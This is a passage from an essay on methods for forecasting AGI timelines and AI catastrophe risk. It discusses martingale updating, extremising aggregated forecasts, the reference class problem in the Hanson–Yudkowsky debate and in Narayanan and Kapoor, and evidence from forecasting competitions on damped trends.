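People who follow AI often find that their forecasts keep moving in the same direction. Metaculus's median date for AGI, for example, moved from about 2070 to about 2033 in six years. Opponents of shrinking argue that if forecasters expect this trend to continue, they should move their dates earlier now, while shrinking would move them later.

A coherent forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives an example with GPT-6, which was then a hypothetical future model. Someone gives it an 80% chance of being frighteningly capable. They would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Their risk estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% =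 42%. They can be 80% confident that this estimate will rise, but it would rise by 8 points or fall by 32, so the expected change is zero.

It follows that a person should see at most a 1 in *x* chance of their own probability ever reaching *x* times its current level. Someone at 1% should see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Thorstad should see at most a 0.01% chance of ever meeting evidence that takes him above 0.2%. Someone who is 99.99% sure of disaster should likewise see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

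Readers who shrink an estimate can use this to check the result. The reader who cut a 25% risk to 5.5% should think there is at most a 22% chance that they will ever agree with the forecaster's 25%. If they expect to reach 25% after seeing the next few models, 5.5% is too low by their own standards.

Carlsmith failed a similar check. In a 2021 report he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied about a 92% chance that humanity would be all right if such AI arrived. But when he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more afraid than that. He more than doubled his estimate soon afterwards. He had followed AI closely for years, and blames part of the mistake on a gut feeling that the future would be normal. A reader who had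 shrunk his 5% towards a lower base rate to correct for overconfidence would have lowered an estimate that Carlsmith himself came to think was too low.

A coherent forecaster can expect to move towards an outcome that they think is unlikely. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. The passengers think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The passengers are therefore 80% confident that they will pass the first mile without seeing the sign and raise their risk to 10%, even though they will probably survive. The rule still holds, because 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0% = 8%. Similarly, a person who thinks that AGI is likely and probably safe can expect to become more worried as it approaches.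 But the increase is small, and somebody who jumps from 8% to 50% on not seeing the sign has learned something else or was wrong before.

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to the time left until its median date. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, the median is always about seven years away. A forecaster who holds this view is being coherent when they move their median date one year later for each year that passes without AGI.

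Past movement in one direction also doesn't prove that more will follow. Forecasters who have already drawn the lesson of 2020–2026 may now be as likely to move their timelines later as earlier. And Carlsmith notes that people should defer to their future opinion only if they trust it. A nervous flyer knows that a crash will seem more likely once the plane is in the air, but that is no reason to think it more likely while still on the ground. The martingale argument can show that a reader is inconsistent to shrink an estimate while expecting to reverse the change later, but it gives no grounds for choosing between a consistent person at 1% and a consistent person at 50%.

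### Why an average may already be too cautious

Most of the later AGI dates are averages or medians from groups. For these, experimental evidence supports the opponents of shrinking. Researchers have often improved a group's average by extremising it, which means moving it further from the starting point, the opposite of shrinking.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, use a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin to explain why it can work. Somebody picks a coin at random. Two forecasters each see one flip of it come up heads, and each correctly gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. If they saw the same flip, 2/3 is also the best combined estimate. If they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice and the best estimate is 4/5, but the average of their forecasts is still 2/3.

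The average is too low in the second case because each forecaster started from the same prior of 1/2 and updated on only one flip. In log odds, the best estimate is the prior plus both pieces of evidence, but averaging adds only half of their total. With a hundred forecasters who each had different evidence, averaging would add only a hundredth of the total. An average of this kind has already shrunk the evidence, so a reader who shrinks it again makes the error larger.

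Jonathan Baron and colleagues made the same point in a 2014 paper, *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. As Lichtendahl and colleagues quote them, if every forecaster said 60% based on different information, someone who knew all of it could be much more confident. With a prior of 50%, five such forecasters would justify 88%. Baron and colleagues' other reason is that random mistakes pull the average towards the middle, because someone who should say 98% can err a long way downwards but hardly at all upwards.

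The usual method of extremising raises the average odds to a power greater than 1, which multiplies the log odds by the same number. Much of the evidence comes from work that the American government began funding in 2010, in which teams competed to find the best ways of collecting and combining forecasts of world events (*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, 2026). In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) fitted a single power of this kind to forecasts by more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events. Their formula was more accurate than several widely used ways of combining forecasts. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner and colleagues (2014) corrected each person's forecasts for miscalibration, then averaged the log odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% over a simple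 average and gave better answers on 86% of the problems. Some of that gain came from correcting individuals and from averaging log odds instead of probabilities, so the gain from extremising alone is smaller.

Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, later compared several methods on 899 resolved Metaculus questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts. The average of the log odds had a Brier score of 0.116. Multiplying that average by 1.55, the factor that worked best on these questions, improved the score to 0.111. Choosing a factor after seeing the answers can exaggerate its benefit, so he also tried a factor of about 1.73, which Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had derived from theory, and it did equally well.

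These gains are modest, and they depend on forecasters knowing different things. Lichtendahl and colleagues give an example in which extremising does harm. Two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Before seeing any data, both consider every default rate equally likely, so they start at 50%. Each then sees the records of two past borrowers. The first expert sees two defaults and says 75%. The second sees one default and one repayment and says 50%. Their average is 62.5%. If they saw four different borrowers, three of the four defaulted, and the right answer is 67%. But if they both saw the same defaulting borrower, there were only three borrowers, two of whom defaulted, and the right answer is 60%. The average is then too extreme, and shrinking it slightly would make it more accurate.

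Lichtendahl and colleagues point out that experts often share training, data and models. In their model for equally informed experts, the combined weight on the experts' evidence is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *k* is the number of experts and *ρ* is the correlation between what they know. For ten experts, the weight is 10 if they know entirely different things, 1.8 if the correlation is 0.5, and 1.1 if it is 0.9. The exact amount of extremising also depends on how the model converts probabilities into evidence, but it falls as the correlation rises. AI forecasters read the same test results, the same essays and one another, so their combined forecast may need little extremising.

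The tournament record is also less settled than the early papers suggest. AI Impacts noted that more recent data made the success of extremising in the government's tournament look like a fluke. A researcher who helped develop the theory behind the 1.73 commented on Sevilla's post that the number protects against the worst case. He suspected that people should extremise less when forecasters agree closely, since agreement suggests that they know the same things.

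Supporters and opponents of shrinking disagree mainly about why forecasters differ. Under the argument from noise, forecasters differ because they make mistakes, so a reader should average their forecasts and then discount the result, while under the argument for extremising, they differ because each knows different things. In real groups, both are true. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*) separated the two effects in forecasts from geopolitical tournaments and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduce bias and combine information from different people. An average can therefore be free of most individual mistakes and still leave out much of what the group knows.

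### Away from what?

Extremising still raises the question of reference classes, because it needs a starting point to move forecasts away from. Early methods used 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues illustrate the problem with forecasts of rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A forecast of 30% there is already three times the base rate, but extremising it away from 50% would shrink it towards the base rate. They argue that the starting point should be the base rate that all the forecasters shared before they looked at their own evidence.

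For the risk of an AI catastrophe, the choice of starting point can determine whether extremising raises or lowers the estimate. Suppose a group's average is 10%. Extremising it away from 50% with an exponent of 2 squares the odds, from 1:9 to 1:81, and lowers the estimate to 1.2%. But if the group started from a base rate of 2%, its average is already above that, so extremising raises it. Multiplying the distance from 2% in log odds by 1.5 gives 21%.

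| Starting point | Result with a factor of 1.5 | Result with a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 21% | 38% |
| 1% | 27% | 55% |

The starting point also mattered in the Metaculus test. About 36% of the questions had resolved positively, and when Sevilla extremised away from 36% instead of 50%, the Brier score fell from 0.111 to 0.106. He knew the 36% only because the questions had already resolved, though he found signs that the rate was fairly stable over time. There is no such rate to look up for AI catastrophes. A reader of his post suggested asking well-calibrated people without special knowledge of the subject, then extremising the experts' forecasts away from their answer. In AI forecasting, the superforecasters could provide that answer if they had not already read what the experts had written.

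The same applies to dates. Satopää and Ungar (2015) show that averaged estimates of ordinary quantities also need to be moved away from the overall mean. The LEAP experts' median is 2050, which is 24 years away. If we treat that median as an average and assume the experts all started from a base rate of forty years, extremising by a factor of 1.5 gives 40 + 1.5 × (24 − 40) = 16 years, or 2042. Half-weight shrinkage towards the same forty years gave 2058. If the experts started from ten years instead, the same factor gives 31 years, or 2057.

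## The third view: unprecedented events have no reference class

In the last example, changing the assumed base rate from forty years to ten moved the experts' AGI date from 2042 to 2057. Some people think no one could determine which base rate is right, because no past event resembles AGI or an AI catastrophe closely enough. If so, forecasters have no base rate to shrink an estimate towards or extremise it away from.

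### One person, several death rates

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. The logician John Venn described it in the nineteenth century, noting that every individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Suppose a fifty-year-old woman smokes and runs marathons. Suppose also that in her country 4 in 1,000 people her age die each year, compared with 8 in 1,000 smokers her age and 2 in 1,000 marathon runners her age. All three figures can be accurate, and all three apply to her, so good records alone don't determine her chance of dying.

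Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That rules out the 4, because fifty-year-old smokers are a narrower class than fifty-year-olds. It doesn't settle whether to use the 8 or the 2, because neither group contains the other. Smokers who run marathons would be a better match, but if the records cover only forty of them, a single death gives a rate of 25 in 1,000. Narrowing the class further leaves even fewer people, and eventually only the woman herself.

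Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this problem arises under every interpretation of probability, not only the one that defines it as frequency. Someone who counts equally likely possibilities has to choose how to divide them up. Someone who thinks of probability as a physical tendency has to say which set-up has the tendency. People who treat it as a degree of belief can avoid the choice, but only by allowing any coherent number, and then their theory gives no guidance about the woman. Hájek concluded that probabilities are always relative to a condition, such as her chance of dying given that she smokes. On this account there is no single "real" chance, but an insurer still has to pick a condition. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a degree of belief leaves open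 which objective facts should constrain it.

Because life insurers have many customers, they can group them in several ways, predict next year's deaths from each grouping and keep the grouping that predicts best. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem in this way across many predictions, but they can't solve it for one individual. Someone forecasting the effects of AI has only one case, so they can't test reference classes this way.

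### Three ways to justify a number

The best-known version of this objection for AI comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments relying on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, though not to academics or companies making such estimates. A state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, they argue, and a number alone doesn't provide one. They consider three ways to justify such a number and reject all of them.

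Narayanan and Kapoor treat the quality of a reference class as a matter of degree, with coin tosses at the best end. For car accidents, switching from one set of past drivers to another might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Geopolitical events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, suggested that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor place human extinction from AI much further along the scale, since past animal extinctions and deadly accidents are no guide to whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Data on AI itself don't solve this problem. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a trend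 in deaths caused by AI would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current technology and not the systems people are worried about.

Forecasters can sometimes use theory in place of past cases. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that AGI needs from the computing power of the brain, but their assumptions are much shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates, and the result has no bearing on whether people would keep control.

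Forecasters are then left with personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found ordinary speculation instead of quantitative models.

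A good forecasting record could still seem like a reason for trust. They reply that exaggerating small risks hardly changes a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. It would take on the order of a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score.

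That figure depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 is enough. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 separate events that really have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen. If the 1% forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. Scoring can therefore expose exaggerated risks given enough questions, but nobody has 300 resolved questions that resemble AI extinction, so the problem with track records is mostly the reference class problem again.

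### Uncertainty without a probability

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. People who apply his distinction to AI think that a single probability hides how little anyone knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains the difference with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, of which one has a star and two are blank. If each hidden side has a chance *q* of carrying a star, the chance of rolling a star is

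(1 + 3*q*) / 6

If we assume the hidden sides are like the visible ones, *q* is one third, and so is the answer. But because the person hasn't seen those sides, Lohn would report two further numbers, and the gap between them measures the person's ignorance. Belief, the strength of the evidence in favour, is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star. Plausibility, what remains after removing the evidence against, is 4/6, because four sides could have one.

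For AI, an expert would divide a total of 1 among evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. Two experts who both say 25% might divide it very differently, one into 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and the other into 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. A quarter of each expert's evidence favours catastrophe, but the second expert has almost no evidence. Lohn also discounts experts for unreliability. If an expert splits the total 0.2 to 0.8 with no ignorance, an analyst who considers the expert 30% reliable changes the split to 0.06, 0.24 and 0.70. This is shrinkage with a weight of 0.3 on the expert's estimate, except that the other 0.7 goes to ignorance instead of a base rate.

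The method describes ignorance well, but it is less useful to someone who has to act. A $1 ticket that pays $4 if the die shows a star is worth buying if the chance of a star is above 25%. That threshold lies between the Belief of 17% and the Plausibility of 67%, so those two numbers don't determine whether to buy the ticket. A person who buys it to make money is betting that *q* is above 1/6, even if they refuse to estimate *q*. For the expert who is almost entirely ignorant, Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%, a range that includes the break-even point of nearly any policy.

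Governments can't avoid the decision either, since leaving AI alone is also a choice. A restriction that costs a thousandth as much as the catastrophe it would prevent is worthwhile if the catastrophe's probability is above 0.1%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is treating the probability as lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor's first answer is to recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, which is sensible as long as such policies are enough. Their second is to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, a principle that doesn't depend on a probability. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

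### Reference class tennis

The dispute over choosing reference classes to suit a conclusion goes back to a 2008 exchange between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) inferred from four past jumps in growth that another was perhaps already due, and would be well overdue within a century. He also argued that the advantage of being first had shrunk with each jump, partly because information had become easier to share. He therefore doubted that a single AI in a basement would take over the world.

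Yudkowsky (2008) replied with an imaginary dialogue in *The Outside View's Domain*. Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep, and he accuses anyone who points out differences between death and sleep of taking the inside view. His opponent asks why life isn't like a candle, which burns out and doesn't light itself again. Each can accuse the other of ignoring the outside view, and they have no way to test which resemblance matters more.

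Yudkowsky later named this "reference class tennis". In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he countered Hanson's growth jumps and the class of failed prophecies with his own class, which contained the origin of life and the beginning of human design. His class suggests that people who expect things to go on much as before will look far too conservative. Whatever happens, one of the three classes will seem the obvious choice in hindsight. Yudkowsky, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, had already defined the outside view more strictly in 2005, as finding out what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing."

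In *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson answered that he had never called his reference class the only one or the best. Any statistical analysis involves choosing which cases and variables to include, and people disagree more about those choices when they know less. But the same is true of the inside view, where an analyst must pick a few factors to model and guess their values. He saw no general reason for greater uncertainty to favour inside views.

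Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument that November in posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky accepted that past cases are the best guide to delays in familiar projects, and that engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they understand its parts. For something new, he proposed a "weak inside view", which reasons from causes but draws only loose conclusions, and only when the arguments strongly favor one side. One of his examples was Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips. Because human engineers produced that trend, he expected progress to speed up if minds running a million times faster replaced them, but he would not say by how much.

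Hanson replied that all reasoning ignores some features and keeps others. The colour of a hammer, for example, matters to someone hanging it on a wall but not to someone carrying it in a toolbox. For AI, he trusted the concepts that economists had tested over decades of studying growth. Yudkowsky asked why farming and self-improving AI belonged together at all. He said that calling both "singularities" nearly assumed the conclusion, and that any good reason for grouping them would have to come from a view about causes.

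Yudkowsky seems right that choosing a class takes causal judgment, but the class can still be useful. When he asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of growth jumps failed to continue, Hanson gave that a probability between a quarter and a half, which is a reasonable way to use a doubtful class. Yudkowsky's own method doesn't support a date or a percentage. Yet by Hanson's account, Yudkowsky apparently put the chance of a single AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful above 10%, while Hanson put it below 1%.

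### What an imperfect class is worth

Every event is unprecedented under some description. A software manager can always say that no earlier project had the same team and customer, but most software projects still finish late. Since resemblance is a matter of degree, readers should give a class less weight the less similar it is, not drop it at the first difference. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves open with an example that depends on a base rate. They ask whether we would take seriously an unexplained forecast of an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. We wouldn't, largely because no aliens have landed in recorded history.

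Readers also don't have to pick one class. Suppose three classes give base rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% for some disaster, and a reader thinks the chances that each is the right guide are 50%, 30% and 20%. The combined base rate is

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.35%

A second reader who swaps the largest and smallest weights gets 2.8%. The two readers now disagree by a factor of two, but would have disagreed by a factor of fifty if each had used only their favourite class. Someone who wants a particular answer can still adjust the weights or add a fourth class, but others can see and challenge those choices. The calculation assumes that one of the listed classes is a fair guide. A person who doubts this should reserve some weight for "none of these", and then has to say what they would believe in that case.

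Even a very vague base rate limits which forecasts are reasonable. If people can agree only that it lies between 0.01% and 10%, a forecaster who says 99% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 900 if the base rate is 10%, and nearly a million if it is 0.01%. A sceptic who says one in a million needs similarly strong evidence in the other direction, with a ratio of 100 if the base rate is 0.01% and about 110,000 if it is 10%.

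### The raw estimates have the same problem

If nothing in the past is informative about an AI catastrophe, forecasters lose one way to support their estimates, whether they say 25% or 0.001%. The objection therefore doesn't justify leaving raw estimates unshrunk. It removes the base rate that a reader would shrink them toward, but it also gives the reader less reason to believe them.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that low estimates are guesses too, but they mostly discuss why estimates may be too high. For example, people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about it may be more likely to take up forecasting. They mention reasons for underestimating the risk only in a footnote, where they say the burden of proof is on those who use high numbers to justify restrictions. That rule doesn't make low numbers more accurate, though it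 may be a fair one for making laws.

They also suggest that scoring rules encourage forecasters to report the higher end of their range, because a very low forecast scores very badly if the event happens. But they say in another footnote that the rules reward people for reporting their average. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%. This is much nearer the higher figure, but it isn't inflated, because if they judged the odds correctly on many such questions, about 0.5% of the events would happen. So people who are very unsure about a risk will often give a higher estimate than people who are confident it is tiny.

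The objection is weaker for timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, because similar questions resolve often enough for forecasters to build a track record. They criticize how the milestones are defined. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number. But the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought meant little for policy.

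### Whether comparison classes help forecasters

The best-known experimental evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the US government's forecasting tournaments. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training consistently improved Brier scores over four years, by 6 to 11% compared with an untrained control group. A score of 0.20 would fall to between 0.178 and 0.188. In a master class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said the training gave people simple rules for making a first estimate, "especially the use of comparison classes".

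The improvement is modest but took little effort to achieve, and the control group makes it better evidence than a correlation between habits and accuracy. The experiment doesn't show how much comparison classes contributed, because the course also warned people about common biases and taught them some political science. Chang and colleagues say future work should isolate which parts helped, and on which kinds of problem.

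The method also suited the project's questions much better than it suits most questions about AI. In September 2011, for example, the project asked who would be inaugurated as president of Russia the following year. A forecaster could look up how often the favourite of a ruling party wins, and would learn the answer within months. Some AI questions are similar. A forecaster predicting whether a model will reach a given score on a test by next summer can check how quickly earlier models improved on comparable tests. The date of AGI is further from anything the project asked, and human extinction is further still. The training study therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. A better test would use questions with known answers, give forecasters comparison classes of varying similarity, and measure how dissimilar a class can be before using it makes their forecasts worse.

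## Do damped trends predict better than undamped ones?

Researchers test forecasting methods on thousands of real series of sales, prices and economic output. They hide the last stretch of each series, forecast it with competing methods and measure the errors. Several of these tests compare forecasts that extend a trend at its full rate with forecasts that flatten it over time, a correction called damping. Many short AI timelines come from extending a trend, so the results are relevant to how much to trust those timelines.

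### How damping works

Exponential smoothing, a standard method, keeps a running estimate of a series' current level and another of its current trend, the change per step. Both give recent observations more weight. The undamped forecast *h* steps ahead is

level + *h* × trend

and the damped forecast is

level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^*h*) × trend

where φ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a shop sells 100 bicycles a month and sales are rising by 5 a month. The undamped forecast for ten months ahead is 150. If φ is 0.9, sales rise next month by 90% of 5, the month after by 81% of 5, and so on. Ten months of growth then add up to 5.9 times the current trend instead of 10 times, and the forecast is 129. However far ahead the shop looks, the multiplier never exceeds φ/(1 − φ), which is 9, so the forecast never passes 145.

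| φ | Multiplier ten steps ahead | Highest possible multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 7.6 | 19 |
| 1 (undamped) | 10 | No limit |

Gardner and McKenzie developed this form of the method in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985). A computer chooses φ separately for each series by finding the values that would have best predicted each past observation from the ones before it. φ is near 1 for a steady trend and lower for an erratic one. A φ above 1 would make growth accelerate, which they thought "probably a dangerous option" for software that runs unsupervised.

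### The forecasting competitions

Gardner and McKenzie tested the damped trend on data from the contest in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982). The contest used 1,001 series: 302 from firms, 236 from industries, 319 from national economies and 144 on populations. Methods with a straight-line trend had typically overshot at long range. Gardner and McKenzie hid the last 6 observations of each yearly series, the last 8 of each quarterly one and the last 18 of each monthly one, then compared damped and straight-line forecasts of them. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value.

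| Steps ahead | Damped trend | Straight-line trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 14.1% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 20.0% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% |
| All horizons | 16.2% | 18.1% |

Damping cut the average error by about a tenth. The median error fell by less, from 8.8% to 8.4%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from avoiding a few very large errors. Choosing better starting values for the level and trend helped more than damping. That change alone let Gardner and McKenzie reduce the straight-line method's average error from 22.9% in the original contest to 18.1%.

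The benefit of damping also depended on the type of series. In a sample of 111 series, most of the yearly ones had strong trends. The fitting procedure damped only about 20% of those, and the damped and undamped methods were about equally accurate on them. It damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, whose trends were far more erratic, and the damped method was more accurate on them.

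A commercial system by Rudolf Lewandowski damped every series by an amount that depended on how noisy the series was. It generally had the best median error in the original contest, but some enormous errors made its average error poor. When a series had a strong trend, the system's long-range forecasts were well below the actual values. Gardner and McKenzie called this strategy overly conservative, but it had a lower median error than their own method for forecasts more than eight steps ahead. A more complex method by Emanuel Parzen also had a lower median error than theirs at that range, and a lower average error more than twelve steps ahead.

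The third competition, M3, used 3,003 series. On a slightly different percentage measure, the damped trend had an average error of 13.6%, compared with 13.0% for a method called Theta. But Theta also shrinks trends. Gardner notes that later work showed it is equivalent to fitting a straight line through the data and projecting only half its slope. Theta halves the slope at every horizon, whereas damping shrinks the trend more at longer horizons. On a set of telecommunications data, Theta did much worse than the damped trend.

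In *Is there a Golden Rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) reanalyzed 998 of the longer monthly series from M3. The damped trend was the most accurate method overall. ARIMA, a more flexible family of models that predict a series from its own past values and errors, came second on almost every type of series. On stable series, where the same methods kept doing well, ARIMA beat simpler methods such as the undamped straight line by about 35%. They concluded that forecasters should choose a method by studying the series, because an automatic rule to "be conservative" can make forecasts much less accurate. Their results are stronger evidence against ignoring trends than against damping them. Even on the 224 series picked because ARIMA had done best on earlier data, the damped trend was about as accurate as ARIMA.

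The much larger fourth competition, reported in *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. The winning entry, described in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020), combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. Its error was 9.4% lower than that of a benchmark that averaged three simple methods, including the damped trend and the undamped straight line. A system that uses many series to learn when trends persist can therefore do better than a fixed formula, but the result doesn't show that straight-line trends predict well.

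### How large the benefit is, and who decides

Armstrong and colleagues found eight papers that measured the effect of damping variable or unstable trends. Damping improved accuracy in all but one, and the average error reduction was 12%. An earlier review by Armstrong covered largely the same papers but put the reduction at 4.6%, so the estimated benefit depends a good deal on how a reviewer averages the results.

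Their other advice on trends requires more judgment. If experts think the forces acting on a series conflict with its recent trend, forecasters should damp the trend heavily or ignore it. In one paper, this cut error by 31%. If the forecast covers a longer period than the data, forecasters should damp the trend towards zero or average it with trends from similar cases. The evidence for this second rule is one study that predicted new medicines' first-year sales from 13 weeks of data. Using the average growth of similar products cut error by 43% compared with a standard marketing model. This is a small success for reference classes, in a field where similar products are easy to find.

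Gardner agrees that variable trends need damping but objects to leaving the amount to judgment. People find it hard to judge how erratic a series must be to need damping, or to notice in real time that the forces behind it have changed. He also thinks the rule about long forecasts is too cautious. He regularly forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem, and mergers and policy changes often leave him with little relevant history but strong reasons to expect growth. He would instead fit φ to the data and start from the result. When he tried this on a real inventory system, the damped trend reduced the money tied up in stock by 7%, or $30 million, compared with a method that ignored trends. The straight-line method consistently overestimated demand and required absurd amounts of stock.

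### Why flattening the trend helps

McKenzie and Gardner (2010), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, gave the method a theoretical basis by showing that damping is the best way to forecast a series whose trend can break at random. In a simple version, the trend survives each step with probability φ, and after a break the series is as likely to fall as to rise. The chance that the trend is still going after *j* steps is φ^*j*, so the expected growth in that step is φ^*j* times the current trend. Adding up the steps gives the damped forecast. As the forecast extends further ahead, its total growth approaches φ/(1 − φ) times the current trend, and φ/(1 − φ) is also the average number of further steps for which the trend lasts. That is nine steps when φ is 0.9 and one step when φ is 0.5. Gardner says it would be foolish to project any trend at all when φ is 0.5.

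This derivation depends on how steep the trend is after a break. If the new trend is on average as steep as the old one, expected growth doesn't decline and the forecaster shouldn't damp the trend. Damping works on business data because trends there often die out.

The method is also flexible. In *Why the damped trend works* (2009), Gardner and McKenzie fitted it to all 3,003 series from M3. The fitted values gave the full damped-trend model for only 43% or 28% of the series, depending on how they set the starting values. For the rest, the method reduced to a simpler model. The most common of these, for about a quarter of the series, had a fixed early trend that gradually fades.

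In their figures, the undamped cases, where a series keeps its full trend, add up to 15% of all series with one set of starting values and 30% with the other. The share was 5% or 21% among monthly series and 29% or 43% among yearly series. A trend that looks erratic in monthly data is often steadier in yearly data.

### People already damp the trends they see

Experiments since the 1980s show that people who extend a graph by eye put their forecasts below a rising trend line and above a falling one. Michael Lawrence and Spyros Makridakis reported this in 1989 and thought it reflected "a good deal of common sense". Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested three explanations. People might start from the last point and adjust too little, drift towards the average of the other graphs in the experiment, or have learned from experience that growth usually slows.

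In the first experiment, 662 people each saw 20 graphs of 50 sales figures and predicted the next eight. They forecast too low when growth was accelerating, but too high when it was levelling off quickly. People who merely adjusted too little would never forecast too high on a rising curve, so the first explanation fails. Both errors grew when the graphs were noisier. People also gave higher forecasts for the same curve if the other curves they saw were steeper, which supports the second explanation. But in the third experiment each person saw only one graph, and the 965 people whose answers counted still damped straight and accelerating trends, so they must have already had an expectation about growth.

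Damping a trend means shrinking its slope, which Harvey and Reimers consider sensible for anyone unsure how steep the trend is. In their experiments the hidden points continued along the same curve, so damping made people's forecasts less accurate. Damping can help with real series, where growth often slows.

Damping can also produce large errors when growth is exponential. Gideon Keren showed people in Canada and Israel four years of exponentially rising food prices and asked them to forecast later prices. Both groups guessed too low, but the Israelis, who had lived with higher inflation, underestimated by much less. People seem to damp towards the growth they are used to, and few have experienced anything that doubles several times in a few years.

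Someone who forecasts AI progress by eye has therefore probably damped the trend already, and a reader who damps the forecast again may count the same caution twice. A date calculated by extending a fitted curve to a threshold includes no damping unless the modeller added it.

### Damping an AI trend

Damping greatly changes forecast dates. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete has been doubling every four months, and some threshold is ten doublings away. Without damping, AI reaches it in 40 months. If each four-month step produces 95% as many doublings as the one before, AI takes almost 60 months. If each step produces 90% as many, total growth stays below nine doublings and AI never reaches the threshold. Few AI data series are long enough to distinguish 95% from 90% reliably.

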